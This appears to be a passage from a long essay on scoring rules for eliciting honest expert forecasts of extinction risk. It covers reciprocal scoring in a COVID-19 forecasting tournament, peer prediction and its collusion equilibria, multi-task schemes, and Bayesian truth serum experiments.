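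The reciprocal group seems to have followed that advice. If its members had found a way to predict the superforecasters without predicting the outcome, we would expect their forecasts to be closer to the panel's than the Brier group's were. But the Brier group's median was closer on seven of the ten questions, and the reciprocal group's on only three. For COVID-19 cases in New York, the superforecasters' median was 165, the Brier group's was 217 and the reciprocal group's was 243, the same as the control group's.

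This makes sense for an ordinary person forecasting the oil price, who has no idea how a superforecaster's view would differ from her own and so may as well work on the question. But an extinction forecaster who has seen the 2022 results can predict the panel without working on the question. Study 1 did not test what people do when they can see a gap between the panel's likely answer and the right one.

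The superforecasters were also much more accurate than the other groups. Their median error was 0.34 lower than the Brier group's, while the Brier group's was only 0.19 lower than the control group's. They spent over two hours on the survey, against about 40 minutes for the others. There were only 17 superforecasters, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but the choice of forecasters probably mattered more than the scoring rule. The organiser of an extinction tournament has to choose the panel without any record of accuracy on comparable questions.

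### The COVID-19 tournament

Study 2, a tournament in the summer of 2020, used two teams that predicted each other. The final sample was 22 forecasters with strong records. They forecast how many people would die of COVID-19 in the United States in 2020 and 2021, and then how the 2020 total would change if the government immediately adopted each of 13 policies. Eleven were single measures, such as closing schools, and two were bundles. For five of the policies, they also forecast deaths in 2021. The researchers did not register this analysis in advance.

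The researchers estimated each policy's effect by subtracting the deaths forecast under the policy from the deaths forecast without it, then compared how the two teams ranked the policies. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.83 for 2020 and 0.85 for 2021, which had fewer policies to rank. The correlation fell to 0.60 when the researchers replaced the middle forecasts with more optimistic ones (the 25th percentile of deaths), and to 0.74 with more pessimistic ones (the 75th percentile).

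| Policy | Median estimate of deaths prevented in 2020 |
|---|---|
| Mask mandate, stay-at-home order and free masks together | 48,000 |
| Three-week stay-at-home order | 27,500 |
| Ban on gatherings of more than 10 | 22,250 |
| Federal mask mandate | 20,750 |
| Closing schools | 15,000 |
| Federal contact tracing | 8,500 |
| Ban on gatherings of more than 50 | 7,500 |
| $20 billion vaccine prize | 0 |

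These estimates make sense together. The separate estimates for the three measures in the top row add up to 64,750 deaths prevented, which is more than the estimate for all three combined, so the forecasters expected some overlap. They also thought a vaccine prize would come too late to save anyone in 2020.

### Agreement and accuracy

Nobody can observe how many people each policy would have saved, but the forecasts of total deaths did resolve. The median forecast for 2020 was 280,000, and the actual number was just under 379,000, or 35% higher. For 2021, the median forecast was about 110,000, and the forecasters gave only a 5% chance that deaths would exceed 300,000. The United States had already reported just under 317,000 by the end of September.

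The miss for 2020 was less severe because the outcome was within the range the forecasters considered plausible. Karger and colleagues note that the forecasts, made in early August, were comparable to other projections from late September. Two totals from one pandemic are hardly enough to judge a method. Forecasters working for prizes based on actual deaths might have made the same mistake, but nobody could have detected it from the teams' agreement.

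A little algebra shows why. Let θ be the true number, and let b be an error that both teams share, perhaps because they rely on the same models. Each team also makes an error of its own, ε₁ or ε₂. The two medians are then

M₁ = θ + b + ε₁ and M₂ = θ + b + ε₂,

and the difference between them is

M₁ − M₂ = ε₁ − ε₂.

Reciprocal scoring does not penalize an error that both teams share. If one team had forecast 275,000 deaths and the other 285,000, both would have been about 100,000 too low, but forecasters close to those numbers would have earned nearly the full prize because the two forecasts differed by only 10,000.

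The average of the two medians is wrong by b + (ε₁ + ε₂)/2, where b is the error the teams share and ε₁ and ε₂ are their separate errors. Adding more teams reduces the contribution of the separate errors but not b. Karger and colleagues combined their two teams partly because averaging tends to cancel opposing biases. On extinction, however, the important biases may well point in the same direction, since forecasters read the same arguments and nobody has seen the event happen.

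The two teams' agreement is still useful, because a correlation of 0.83 makes it unlikely that their rankings were mostly noise. If the rankings had been unrelated, at least one would have been badly wrong, and a policymaker would have had little reason to trust either.

We can't tell whether reciprocal scoring increased the teams' agreement, because no comparison pair of teams worked under another scoring rule. The teams drew on published models and news stories, and the prize gave them a reason to converge. Some of the order also follows from the definitions, since a ban on gatherings of more than 10 includes a ban on gatherings of more than 50.

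Rank correlation also doesn't measure the size of the effects. If both teams had estimated every effect at twice its true size, their rankings would have agreed perfectly with each other and with the truth. Those estimates would be good enough for choosing the most effective policy, but not for deciding whether it was worth its cost.

The forecasters' ranking of the policies could be right even though their death totals were wrong. A mask mandate that prevents about 7% of deaths will save more people when the pandemic is worse, and so will the other policies. If all the effects grow in proportion, a forecast that starts from too few deaths understates every effect without changing the order.

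Karger and colleagues looked for support for the forecasts in later research. An analysis of 114 areas in Europe found that limits on large gatherings were among the least effective measures, and the forecasters had also ranked a ban on gatherings of more than 50 among the least effective. The analysis also found some evidence that stricter mask policies did more than closing schools and universities, as the forecasters had predicted. But the forecasters ranked a stay-at-home order above every other single policy, while several later studies found only weak evidence that such orders worked.

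The authors suggest that their hypothetical order was stricter than most real ones. Another explanation, from Astral Codex Ten, is that scientists had estimated what a stay-at-home order adds to narrower restrictions, whereas the forecasters had estimated its total effect. Either could be right. But if differences in definition can explain the mismatch, they also make the matches less impressive. The authors advise caution about these comparisons.

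### What the exit survey adds

Twelve of the 19 forecasters in the exit survey said they had always reported their exact beliefs. Among the other seven, the average gap between their reports and their beliefs was 15%, which the authors describe as minimal.

How much a 15% shift matters depends on what the forecasts are for. On a baseline of 285,000 deaths, the median given in the paper's appendix, it is about 43,000 deaths, twice the estimated effect of a mask mandate. If a forecaster shifted all her numbers by the same proportion, the estimated effects would change by only 15% and the policies would stay in the same order. If she shifted only some of them, the distortion could be larger than the effect she was trying to estimate. The survey does not distinguish these cases, and it relies on people's own accounts of their honesty.

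Forecasts of extinction risk would probably shift by more than 15%. Someone who believes the risk is 3% and expects the other team to say 0.4% has a much stronger reason to depart from her belief than most people forecasting COVID-19 deaths had. A shift of only 15% would hardly matter, since it would turn a forecast of 1% into 0.85% or 1.15%.

### The missing experiment

Karger and colleagues' paper carries a notice that it has not been peer reviewed. As of October 2026, there appears to be no journal version and no independent replication of either study. The most helpful experiment would randomly assign forecasters either to pairs of teams that predict each other or to teams competing on accuracy against outcomes, and give all of them the same large set of questions that resolve within a few months. The set would include some questions on which a popular source is misleading, so that a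 forecaster who knows better has to choose between the truth and the other team's likely median.

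## Peer prediction: paying a report for what it says about other reports

Output agreement fails on the example panel because an expert who judges "above" does best by answering "below", as she expects 68% of her colleagues to do. The whole panel then answers "below" in both worlds, so the organiser learns nothing from the answers.

The same idea has worked well for simpler tasks. In the ESP Game, two strangers type labels for the same picture and score when their labels match. Waggoner and Chen, in *Information Elicitation Sans Verification*, treat its success as a paradox, because it seems to need none of the assumptions theorists rely on. Part of the explanation may be that someone who sees a dog expects most other people to see a dog. Rewarding agreement discourages honesty when a person expects most others not to share her honest answer. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Eliciting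 Informative Feedback*, give the example of an eBay buyer who has a bad experience with a seller whose record is excellent. She still expects the next buyer to be satisfied, so she will not report the problem if she is rewarded for agreement. An expert who is unusually worried about extinction would have the same reason not to report her honest forecast.

### Scoring a prediction instead of a match

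In 2005, Miller and his co-authors published a fix they called peer prediction. The expert still gives only her answer. The organiser works out what that answer implies about a randomly chosen colleague's report, and scores this prediction against what the colleague says. On the example panel, the implied chance that the colleague will say "above" is 32% if the expert says "above" and 15% if she says "below". Under the logarithmic rule, her score is the logarithm of the probability that her answer implied for the colleague's actual report.

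| Her answer | Implied chance that the colleague says "above" | Score if he says "above" | Score if he says "below" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above | 32% | −1.13 | −0.39 |
| Below | 15% | −1.91 | −0.16 |

If her colleagues are honest, an expert who judges "above" expects

0.32 × (−1.13) + 0.68 × (−0.39) = −0.63

for saying so, and

0.32 × (−1.91) + 0.68 × (−0.16) = −0.72

for saying "below". An expert who judges "below" expects −0.42 if she is honest and −0.50 if she is not. Honest reporting is now an equilibrium. The organiser can add a constant to every score so that nobody has to pay him.

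The "above" expert still thinks her colleague will probably disagree, but she reports honestly because a match on the rarer answer earns more. Saying "above" instead of "below" gains her 0.77 if he says "above" and loses her 0.23 if he says "below", so it is the better answer whenever she thinks there is more than a 23% chance that he will say "above".

If she expects her colleagues to be honest, she puts it at 32%, not far above the 23% she needs to report "above" herself. If she suspects that more than about three in ten of the colleagues who judge "above" won't report it, her estimate falls below 23% and she should keep quiet too. If others reason the same way, her suspicion will be correct.

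The panel also has only two kinds of expert, but real experts hold a range of estimates. Someone who puts the risk at 1.2% probably expects much the same answers from her colleagues as someone who puts it at 0.8%, so the point at which experts switch from "below" to "above" need not be 1%. Miller and colleagues show how to draw the categories so that people choose the right one when there are two possible states of the world, but they leave more complicated cases open.

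### The stock answer that pays better

Suppose everyone on the panel says "below" regardless of what they think. Each expert scores −0.16, while honest experts average −0.46. Nobody gains by departing alone, since an expert who says "above" when everyone else says "below" scores −0.39. The panel therefore has an uninformative equilibrium that pays everyone more than honesty does and requires no work. (If everyone says "above", that is an equilibrium too, but it pays only −1.13.)

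A different scoring formula would not remove the problem. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) cites a proof by Radu Jurca and Boi Faltings for two people answering one question with two possible answers. Any scheme that asks only for their answers and makes honesty an equilibrium also has an uninformative equilibrium that pays more.

Larger payments don't help either. An expert who does no research and reports "below" while her colleagues report honestly expects a score of −0.475, only 0.017 less than if she formed a judgment and reported it. Miller and colleagues point out that the organiser can multiply all the scores by a constant large enough to make the work worth doing. If the work costs an expert $100 of her time, each point has to be worth about $5,900, which puts the best and worst possible payments about $10,000 apart. But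 she then earns about $1,700 more when everyone says "below" than when everyone is honest, and she also saves the $100. Multiplying the scores raises the reward for work and the gain from everyone saying "below" in proportion, so the gain stays about 17 times as large as the reward.

Miller and his co-authors suggest several defences against collusion. The organiser can choose each person's partner at random after the answers are in, look for suspicious patterns, and call in an outside expert to check, though no outside expert knows the answer to a question about extinction. The organiser can also balance the payments, so that one participant's payment comes from another. The panel as a whole then can't earn more by giving a stock answer, but it can't earn more by being honest either, so its members still do better by skipping the work.

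### What the organiser has to know

To turn "above" into 32% and "below" into 15%, the organiser needs the panel's common prior and the share of experts who would say "above" in each world. The experts' incentive to report honestly depends on the organiser getting these numbers roughly right.

Suppose the organiser puts the chance of the high-risk world at 50%, when the experts all started from 20%. He then takes a report of "above" to mean a 43% chance that the colleague says "above", and a report of "below" to mean a 24% chance. An expert who judges "above" expects a payment of −0.654 if she is honest and −0.645 if she lies, so everyone says "below". If he puts the chance at 5% instead, the experts who judge "below" do slightly better by lying, so everyone says "above". The differences in payment are small, but either mistake would leave him with no information. To avoid them, he needs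 to know the probability the experts started from, which is close to what he wanted to ask them in the first place.

For products and films, the organiser can estimate the numbers from thousands of past ratings, but extinction has no such history. Miller and colleagues also suggest asking people for their prior beliefs, preferably before they see the product. That is hard to arrange with experts who have been thinking about extinction for years. *A Robust Bayesian Truth Serum for Small Populations* (Witkowski and Parkes, 2014) makes the same point about opinion polls, where people already hold their opinions when asked. It also cites a proof that no scheme can guarantee honesty if the organiser doesn't know the prior and asks people only for their answers. Bayesian truth serum gets around this by asking each person for a prediction as well.

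Even the right prior would not be enough if experts know more about their colleagues than the organiser does. Miller and his co-authors compare this to the economist Canice Prendergast's model of yes-men, in which an employee has evidence about a project and separate evidence about what the boss thinks of it. No scoring function can get the employee to report the first without the second influencing the report to some degree. An extinction expert who knows which of her colleagues are on the panel, or who has read their published estimates, has both kinds of evidence.

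### Using many questions at once

An organiser needs several questions to tell whether two people agree because they looked at the same evidence or because they both always say "below". *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* (Dasgupta and Ghosh, 2013) rewards two people for agreeing on the same question and subtracts the agreement expected from their answers to different questions.

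For each question that two experts share, the reward is

R = A − B,

where A is 1 if their answers match and 0 if they do not. To find B, the organiser takes the share h₁ of "above" answers that the first expert gave on some other questions, and the share h₂ that the second gave on a separate set. Then

B = h₁h₂ + (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂),

which is how often they would agree if each answered at random with those frequencies. Someone who always says "below" to a partner who does the same gets A = 1 and B = 1, and so earns nothing.

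The table applies this to the example panel, assuming that the experts answer many questions and that each question has an independent 20% chance of being a high-risk case.

| What the two experts do | Agreement on the same question | Agreement on different questions | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both answer honestly | 75.6% | 70.5% | 0.051 |
| Both always say "below" | 100% | 100% | 0 |
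| One is honest, the other always says "below" | 82% | 82% | 0 |
| Both say "above" at random 18% of the time | 70.5% | 70.5% | 0 |

An expert who judges "above" now does better by saying so, even though she expects 68% of her colleagues to disagree. If she says "above", she expects to match 32% of them on this question, against 18% on the others, so she expects to gain. She would expect to lose by saying "below", because she would match 68% on this question but 82% on the others.

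Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that working hard and answering honestly is an equilibrium, and that no other equilibrium pays more. The organiser needs hardly any knowledge of the prior. They also show that honest work is essentially the only equilibrium if each question has even a small chance of including one trustworthy rater, whom the organiser doesn't have to identify. This is much better than Anna's situation in reciprocal scoring, where one conscientious forecaster could not move the median.

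The proof covers questions with two possible answers. With more than two, people may gain by merging answers that tend to occur together. Shnayder and colleagues give the example of two graders who both report a one whenever they think an essay deserves a one or a two. They agree more often than honest graders would, and the deduction doesn't fully cancel the gain. The simple scheme is safe only if seeing one grade makes every other grade less likely. Shnayder and colleagues checked this condition in 325,523 peer assessments from 17 online courses, and it held for about a third of the questions with three grades and for none with more. Estimates of extinction risk, such as "0.1% to 1%" and "1% to 10%", are ordered like grades, so forecasters might gain by merging them too.

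Their solution is called correlated agreement. For each pair of answers i and j, they define

Δᵢⱼ = P(i and j on the same question) − P(i) × P(j).

The organiser counts a pair of answers as a match if Δᵢⱼ is positive, so a two matches a one if those grades occur together more often than chance. As before, he subtracts the matches on different questions. No strategy then pays more than honesty. A stock answer always pays less, but some other strategies that use the evidence may pay the same. According to *The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction* (2021), honesty is strictly best if no two answers have the same pattern of matches. The organiser needs to know only which pairs of answers go together, and he can estimate that from the reports if there are enough questions.

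The computer scientist Yuqing Kong proposed a version in 2020 that needs only four questions when there are two possible answers. The organiser splits the questions into two halves and counts, for each half, how often the two experts gave each combination of answers. He then calculates

(both "above") × (both "below") − (only she says "above") × (only he says "above"),

which is the determinant of the table of counts, and multiplies the results for the two halves. If either expert gives a stock answer, both determinants are zero. On average, no strategy beats honesty whatever the partner does, provided that each of them treats all the questions alike.

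### Few questions, and all of them different

These guarantees depend on the questions being interchangeable. Shnayder and colleagues assume that nothing distinguishes one question from another in advance, and that the evidence on each is independent of the evidence on the rest. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) calls this assumption standard for multi-question schemes. It is reasonable for a set of photographs or student essays. It is less reasonable for an extinction tournament, which might ask about AI, engineered pandemics, nuclear war, climate change and asteroids, and perhaps repeat each question for a few dates.

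Someone who thinks civilisation is fragile will tend to give high estimates for all of these questions. If one hidden fact, such as how well societies recover from disasters, determines the right answer to every question on the panel, two honest experts will agree on different questions as often as on the same one, 75.6% of the time. Their reward is then zero, the same as for a stock answer. If the hidden fact links four out of five pairs of questions, the reward for honesty drops from 0.051 to 0.010. The deduction removes the reward for agreement that comes from a general outlook, even when that outlook is well founded and, as may be true of extinction, is most of what an expert can contribute.

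The differences between the questions cause the opposite problem. Everyone can guess that the conventional answer is "above 1%" for AI and "below 1%" for asteroids. If half the questions are like the first and half like the second, two people who always give the conventional answer agree every time on the same question and about half the time on different ones. They earn 0.5 per question, ten times the honest reward in the table, without thinking about any of the questions. Shnayder and colleagues acknowledge, as other researchers had pointed out, that people can earn more by coordinating on information the organiser did not intend them to use than by reporting honestly. The suggested remedy is to check a random sample of answers against the ground truth, but an extinction tournament has no ground truth to check against.

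An organiser could avoid most of this problem by comparing only similar questions, such as ten questions about pandemics that differ in the pathogen. But a common outlook would link these questions even more closely, and there would still be very few of them. With the panel's numbers, an honest expert expects to score about half a point in total over ten questions, while luck will typically move her total by more than a point.

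Rare answers reduce the reward as well. In Dasgupta and Ghosh's basic model, raters who work hard are right with probability p, and the right answer is "above" with probability q. The honest reward is then proportional to

(2p − 1)² × q(1 − q).

With equally accurate raters, it is about 25 times smaller when q is 1% than when q is 50%. It helps here to ask whether the risk of extinction is above 1% instead of whether extinction will happen, because experts disagree about the first question.

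Researchers have recently begun using peer prediction to evaluate and train language models, which can answer thousands of similar questions. Success with these models would be weak evidence that the method works for a panel of people answering a few dissimilar questions.

### What people do when they are paid this way

Miller and his co-authors expected people to settle on the honest equilibrium, partly because they can't easily communicate and partly because many prefer to tell the truth. Gao, Mao and colleagues tested this in *Trick or Treat* (2014) with 1,988 workers on Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks.

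Players imagined that they were children collecting sweets from a house, which was equally likely to be either of two types. One type gave out 20% M&M's and 80% gummy bears, and the other gave out 70% M&M's and 30% gummy bears. Each player privately received one sweet and told a clown which kind it was. The clown could not check, and paid each player according to what she and the others claimed. Groups of three or four played together for 20 or 30 rounds and saw a summary of earlier claims, but could not talk. Each player received a $1 fee plus a bonus equal to her average payment per round.

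The researchers used four payment rules, all of which made honesty an equilibrium. Two rewarded matching one other player, and the other two, played in groups of four, rewarded agreeing with most but not all of the group.

| Payment rule | Expected pay if all are honest | Pay if all give one stock answer | Games that settled on an uninformative equilibrium | Games that settled on honesty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
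| Match a partner, with more for M&M's | $0.91 | $1.50 or $1.20 | 46% on M&M's | 5% or fewer |
| Match a partner, same pay for either sweet | $0.98 | $1.50 | 36% on gummy bears | under 4% |
| Groups of four, unanimity no longer an equilibrium | $0.90 | $0.80 | under 5%, with three players against one | none |
| Groups of four, unanimity pays badly | $0.50 | $0.15 | under 2% | none |

Under the first rule, a third of the players claimed M&M's throughout, and another third switched to doing so during the game. The second rule, plain output agreement, gave players no financial reason to prefer one sweet to the other, but many groups still settled on a stock answer. Players explained afterwards that they had chosen gummy bears because these were slightly more common, at 55% of all sweets. For a panel on extinction, "below" would be at least as obvious a choice.

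The results for the two four-player rules are more discouraging for the theory, because these rules followed theorists' recommendations by removing the stock answers or making them unprofitable. Groups mostly stopped settling on those answers, but no game settled on honesty. Under the third rule, more than half the players answered almost at random, perhaps because they could not work out what to do. Under the fourth, about a quarter were claiming M&M's by the end, whichever candy they had.

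In a fifth version, people played alone for a flat $0.90 a round. Two-thirds of them told the truth in every round, although they had nothing to gain by it. Under the rules for groups of four, only 16% to 20% did. Gao and colleagues conclude that peer prediction may do harm when telling the truth is about as easy as acting strategically.

Players in this experiment only had to look at a sweet to know what to report, so it doesn't show whether these payments get people to put in effort, which is the better argument for using them. The instructions also deliberately made false claims acceptable, and no player had a reputation at stake. The players learned to coordinate over many rounds with the same partners, whereas an extinction panel may answer only once. The paper suggests a test that reshuffles the groups after every round. Experts may need less practice, though, since they know one another's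 published views before they start.

Other evidence is more favourable. Shnayder and colleagues mention an experiment by Faltings and others in which stock answers did not seem to be a problem, but note that the experiment offered many possible answers, which makes coordination harder. In *Swissnoise*, Garcin and Faltings (2014) ran a public polling platform that compared peer prediction with prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out according to the result. They report that peer prediction can perform about as well. Participants answered questions of public interest, such as who would win an election. They could follow the news and had no particular reason to expect everyone else to ignore it.

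## Bayesian truth serum: rewarding answers that are more common than predicted

Peer prediction works only if the organiser knows roughly what the experts believed before they formed their judgments. In 2004 Drazen Prelec, who studies decision-making at MIT, found a way to get this information from the respondents. In his Bayesian truth serum, each respondent gives an answer and predicts how many people will give each possible answer. The method rewards most the answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted. The organiser needs to know only the list of possible answers.

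### The two parts of the score

Suppose a share x̄ₖ of the respondents gives answer k. The organiser takes everyone's prediction of that share and calculates the geometric mean, ȳₖ, which is an average taken on a logarithmic scale. Everyone who gave answer k receives the information score

log(x̄ₖ / ȳₖ).

If 30% give an answer that the group put at 20%, it scores log 1.5, or 0.41, even though most people chose something else.

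Each respondent also receives a prediction score,

Σ x̄ₖ log(yₖ / x̄ₖ),

where yₖ is her own prediction for answer k and the sum runs over all the answers. A perfect prediction scores zero and any other scores less, so she does best by predicting the shares she expects.

If the two parts have equal weight, the respondents' total scores always add up to zero. The organiser can pay respondents a fee so that few of them lose money. The zero sum also removes one reason to give stock answers. Under peer prediction, the example panel earned more when everyone said "below" than when everyone was honest. Under the truth serum, the average score is zero either way, although giving a stock answer still saves the panel work.

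### Why honesty pays

The scheme relies on people treating their own opinion as evidence about what others think, a pattern psychologists have found many times. In a 1977 experiment, students who were willing to walk around campus wearing a sign that read "Repent" expected more of their fellow students to agree to it than unwilling students did. This inference can be rational, although psychologists first called it a "false consensus" effect, because someone who knows only her own opinion still has a sample of one to estimate from.

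An expert on the example panel who judges "above" expects 32% of her colleagues to agree. She knows that colleagues who judge "below" will predict only 15% for "above", so she expects the average prediction to be about 20%. She therefore expects the group to underestimate how common her answer is. An expert who judges "below" expects 85% of her colleagues to agree and the average prediction to be 83%, so she also expects her answer to be more common than predicted, but only slightly.

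With a large panel of honest experts, the information scores are as follows.

| World | Share who say "above" | Geometric mean of predictions for "above" | Score for "above" | Score for "below" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk | 50% | 22% | +0.83 | −0.42 |
| Low-risk | 10% | 16% | −0.47 | +0.08 |

An "above" expert gives the high-risk world a probability of 56%. If she is honest, she expects

0.56 × 0.83 + 0.44 × (−0.47) = +0.25,

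and if she says "below", she expects −0.20. A "below" expert, who gives the high-risk world 12%, expects +0.02 for honesty and −0.32 for saying "above".

The general proof uses Bayes' rule. Let w be the true state of the world, which fixes how common each opinion is, and let s be a colleague's opinion. The actual share of answer k is P(k) × P(w | k) / P(w), and the share that a colleague with opinion s predicts is P(k) × P(s | k) / P(s). Dividing one by the other cancels P(k), so the information score for answer k equals

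log P(w | k) − (average of log P(s | k) over colleagues) + a term that is the same for every answer.

Giving answer k is therefore like submitting the forecasts of a person who really holds opinion k. The first term is the logarithmic score for that person's forecast of the state of the world, which is highest on average if k is the respondent's true opinion. The second term subtracts the score for that person's forecast of a colleague's opinion, which weakens the incentive to answer honestly. But a colleague's opinion is only a partial clue to the state of the world, so the second effect is never larger than the first. An "above" expert who says "below" loses 0.54 on the first term and gains 0.09 on the second, for a net loss of 0.45, the difference between +0.25 and −0.20.

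Prelec (2019) states in the slides for a talk, *"Truth serum" mechanisms for survey research*, that when everyone is honest, each person's total score equals the logarithm of the probability she gave to the true distribution of opinions, plus a constant. On the example panel, an "above" expert's total is +0.76 in the high-risk world and −0.61 in the low-risk one, while a "below" expert's is −0.76 and +0.07.

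The score also rewards research more than peer prediction did. An expert who forms no judgment does best by answering "below" and predicting that 18% will say "above", which gives her an average score of −0.09. Doing the research and reporting honestly raises her average by 0.09, to zero. The corresponding gain under peer prediction was 0.017, on a scale with a similar range.

### Where a panel of experts breaks the assumptions

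The proof assumes an unlimited number of respondents who share a prior. Respondents with different opinions must have different expectations about the group, and each must believe that the others are answering honestly. Prelec also assumes that respondents care only about their score, which rules out an expert who hopes to influence policy.

Small groups can reverse the incentive to be honest. Witkowski and Parkes give an example with three people in which someone who holds the more common opinion expects a score of −0.45 if she is honest and +0.30 if she lies. Prelec's formula for finite groups leaves out the answers of the respondent and one other person, then adds one to each opinion's count to avoid taking the logarithm of zero. In a group of three, only one answer remains, so the formula can only put an opinion's share at one-third or two-thirds. A popular answer will therefore usually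 look less common than predicted, and a rare one more common.

The same formula gives some experts a reason to misreport their judgment if the example panel has fewer than 15 members. With 12 experts, about the size of each team in the COVID-19 tournament, those who judge "below" score better by saying "above", so everyone reports a high risk.

A larger panel does not help if its members belong to known schools of thought. Suppose everyone knows that 30% of the experts belong to a school that worries about extinction. They will all predict that 30% will say "above", whatever they think. If everyone answers honestly, both answers score zero, so an expert who lies loses nothing.

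When respondents have different priors, a dishonest answer can have a higher expected score than an honest one. If the worried school gets a lot of publicity, one of its members might think that only 20% of the panel will say "above" but that her colleagues, misled by the publicity, will predict 30% on average. She then expects log(0.20/0.30) = −0.41 for her honest answer and log(0.80/0.70) = +0.13 for the opposite one. Nobody could expect her own opinion to be less common than predicted if everyone shared a common prior, but this is an ordinary belief for a member of a prominent minority.

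Weaver and Prelec (2013) acknowledge these problems in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*. They doubt that a prior belief, formed before someone has an opinion, has much psychological reality. They also note that people who share an opinion make quite different predictions, which the theory does not allow, and that honesty is only one of the equilibria. They see whether the method works anyway as a question for experiments.

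### Variants that need less

Witkowski and Parkes designed a robust truth serum that works for groups as small as three. It still assumes a common prior, which the organiser need not know, and it allows only two answers. Each respondent still reports her own answer and predicts what share of the others will say "above". To score her answer, the organiser takes a second person's prediction and moves it up if she said "above" or down if she said "below". The prediction moves by its distance from 0% or 100%, whichever is nearer. The organiser then applies a Brier-type score to the adjusted prediction, using a third person's answer as the outcome.

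Suppose an "above" expert is paired with someone who judges "below" and predicts 15%. That prediction becomes 30% if she says "above" and 0% if she says "below". If she knew both judgments, she would put the chance that the third person says "above" at 26%, so she would expect a much better score from 30%. Averaged over all the cases, honesty raises her score by about 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1, and a "below" expert's by about 0.02. No score is negative, and a prediction of 0% or 100% no longer risks an infinite penalty.

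Choice matching, which Jakša Cvitanić, Prelec and two co-authors published in 2019, doesn't require respondents to share a prior and allows any number of answers. Respondents again predict how the group will answer, and the organiser scores the predictions. Part of a person's pay depends on her own prediction score, and the rest depends on the average score of the others who gave the same answer. An "above" expert thinks that 32% is a better prediction than 15%, so she wants the organiser to group her with the people who predict 32%, which she can arrange by answering honestly. This works as long as she expects people who agree with her to make better predictions than people who don't. The expert from the well-publicised school might not meet even this condition, if she thinks her own side overestimates its support.

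The economist Aurélien Baillon's Bayesian markets don't ask respondents to predict other people's answers, and according to Prelec, they need neither a common prior nor a large sample. Respondents answer yes or no and can then trade an asset whose value is the share of people who answered yes. Those who answered yes may only buy it, and those who answered no may only sell. Suppose the asset pays one dollar times the share of the example panel that says "above", and the price is 23 cents. An "above" expert thinks the asset is worth 32 cents and wants to buy, while a "below" expert thinks it is worth 15 cents and wants to sell. Each has to answer honestly to make the trade she wants. The method works only for questions with two possible answers, and only if the price lies between the two valuations.

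All these schemes treat every respondent's opinion as equally well informed. *Collective Revelation* (Goel, Reeves and Pennock, 2009) drops that assumption by also asking each expert how she would change her estimate if she saw hypothetical new evidence. An expert who already has a lot of evidence should barely change her estimate.

Take two experts who estimate how often some event occurs. The first says 40% and the second 10%. The organiser asks what they would say after seeing ten more cases, in five of which the event occurred. The first moves to 45% and the second to just under 17%. If the current estimate is a and the revised one is b, then the expert's beliefs carry the weight of

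(5 − 10b) / (b − a)

observations, which comes to 10 for the first expert and 50 for the second. If the common prior was worth two observations and centred on 50%, the first expert has privately seen three occurrences in 8 cases, and the second has seen four in 48. Pooling all of it gives an estimate of 14%, whereas a simple average of the two experts would give 25%.

To reward honesty, the organiser scores the predictions implied by each expert's reports against the evidence he infers that the others hold. But he has to know the common prior to do this, which is also a problem with peer prediction. The experts' evidence also has to be independent. Goel and colleagues show why with three coins, of which Alice and Bob each see two. If both honestly report one head and one tail, nobody can tell whether there are two heads or two tails overall, because they may have seen the same head or the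 same tail. Extinction experts have read many of the same papers, and the scheme would count those papers once for each reader. When the question is about the survival of a single species, it is also hard to say what ten more cases would be.

### Tests with invented names

Weaver and Prelec tested the truth serum by asking people whether they recognised various names and terms, a third of which did not exist. In the first experiment, 133 people on two university campuses saw 72 items, such as historical figures and scientific terms. They also predicted how many others would claim to recognise each one.

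One group heard that a scoring method published in *Science* rewarded honesty, and that the top-scoring third of participants would each receive $25. In the control group, a random third received $25. Within each group, some people also earned 10 cents for every item they claimed to recognise, which gave them a reason to lie. A second experiment had 117 students and 60 items. It raised the payment for claiming to recognise an item to 25 cents, based the truth serum payment directly on the score for each item, and showed people their earnings after every answer.

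| Group | Invented items "recognised", first experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 20% | 24% |
| Paid for each item recognised | 42% | 55% |
| Truth serum | 14% | 13% |
| Truth serum, and paid for each item recognised | 14% | 16% |

People under the truth serum claimed to recognise real items about as often as the control group did, so they had not started to deny everything. The formula had no information about which items were real, but in the first experiment's truth serum group, claiming to know an invented item scored −0.99 on average and denying it scored +0.34. In the second experiment, people with higher total scores were better at telling real items from invented ones, with a correlation of 0.69.

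The results were different in the group that was paid to exaggerate without the truth serum, even though the researchers had asked its members to answer honestly. When Weaver and Prelec applied the formula to this group's answers, claiming to know an invented item scored +0.23 and denying knowledge of it scored only +0.08. Members lied more often than they expected one another to, which made the lies surprisingly common. The formula favored honest answers only where most people were already giving them.

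In his slides, Prelec describes a different kind of check, from a 2018 survey of American voters. The 20% of respondents with the lowest truth serum scores gave voting intentions that poorly matched their later reported behaviour. The study was unpublished when he presented it.

### The score or the promise

In the first two experiments, participants received payments based on their scores and were told that honesty would pay. Either could have made them more honest. To separate the two, Weaver and Prelec dropped the promise in their third experiment. Twenty-seven people took the same 60-item survey and saw a payment after each answer, but they were not told where it came from or asked to be truthful.

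Overall they claimed to recognise 19% of the invented items, compared with 24% in the control group and 13% in the group that had heard the promise. But they improved as they went along. Over the last 15 items, they made fewer false claims than either other group, though only the difference from the control group was statistically significant.

This shows that people can learn from the payments alone. However, Weaver and Prelec took the payments from a fixed list based on the second experiment's truth serum group, whose members had heard the promise and mostly answered honestly. The 27 newcomers therefore did not have to work out whether the others were being honest, which is the hard part of reaching the truthful equilibrium. They also had dozens of similar questions to learn from, with feedback after each one, while a panel that answers a single question about extinction has no such practice.

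Other evidence suggests that the promise can work on its own, without the score. Prelec calls this the "intimidation" method. He helped run an anonymous survey that asked more than 2,000 academic psychologists about their own research practices. The researchers told some of them that truthful answers would increase a donation to a charity of their choice, and linked to the *Science* paper without explaining the scoring. They told the others only that a donation would be made.

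With the promise, the share who admitted to falsifying data rose from 0.6% to 1.7%. The share who admitted to stopping data collection early because they had the result they wanted rose from 15.6% to 22.5%, and the share who admitted to presenting an unexpected finding as if they had predicted it rose from 27% to 35%. For most of the other practices, the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Nobody knows the true rates, so the increases show greater honesty only if people rarely admit to things they haven't done.

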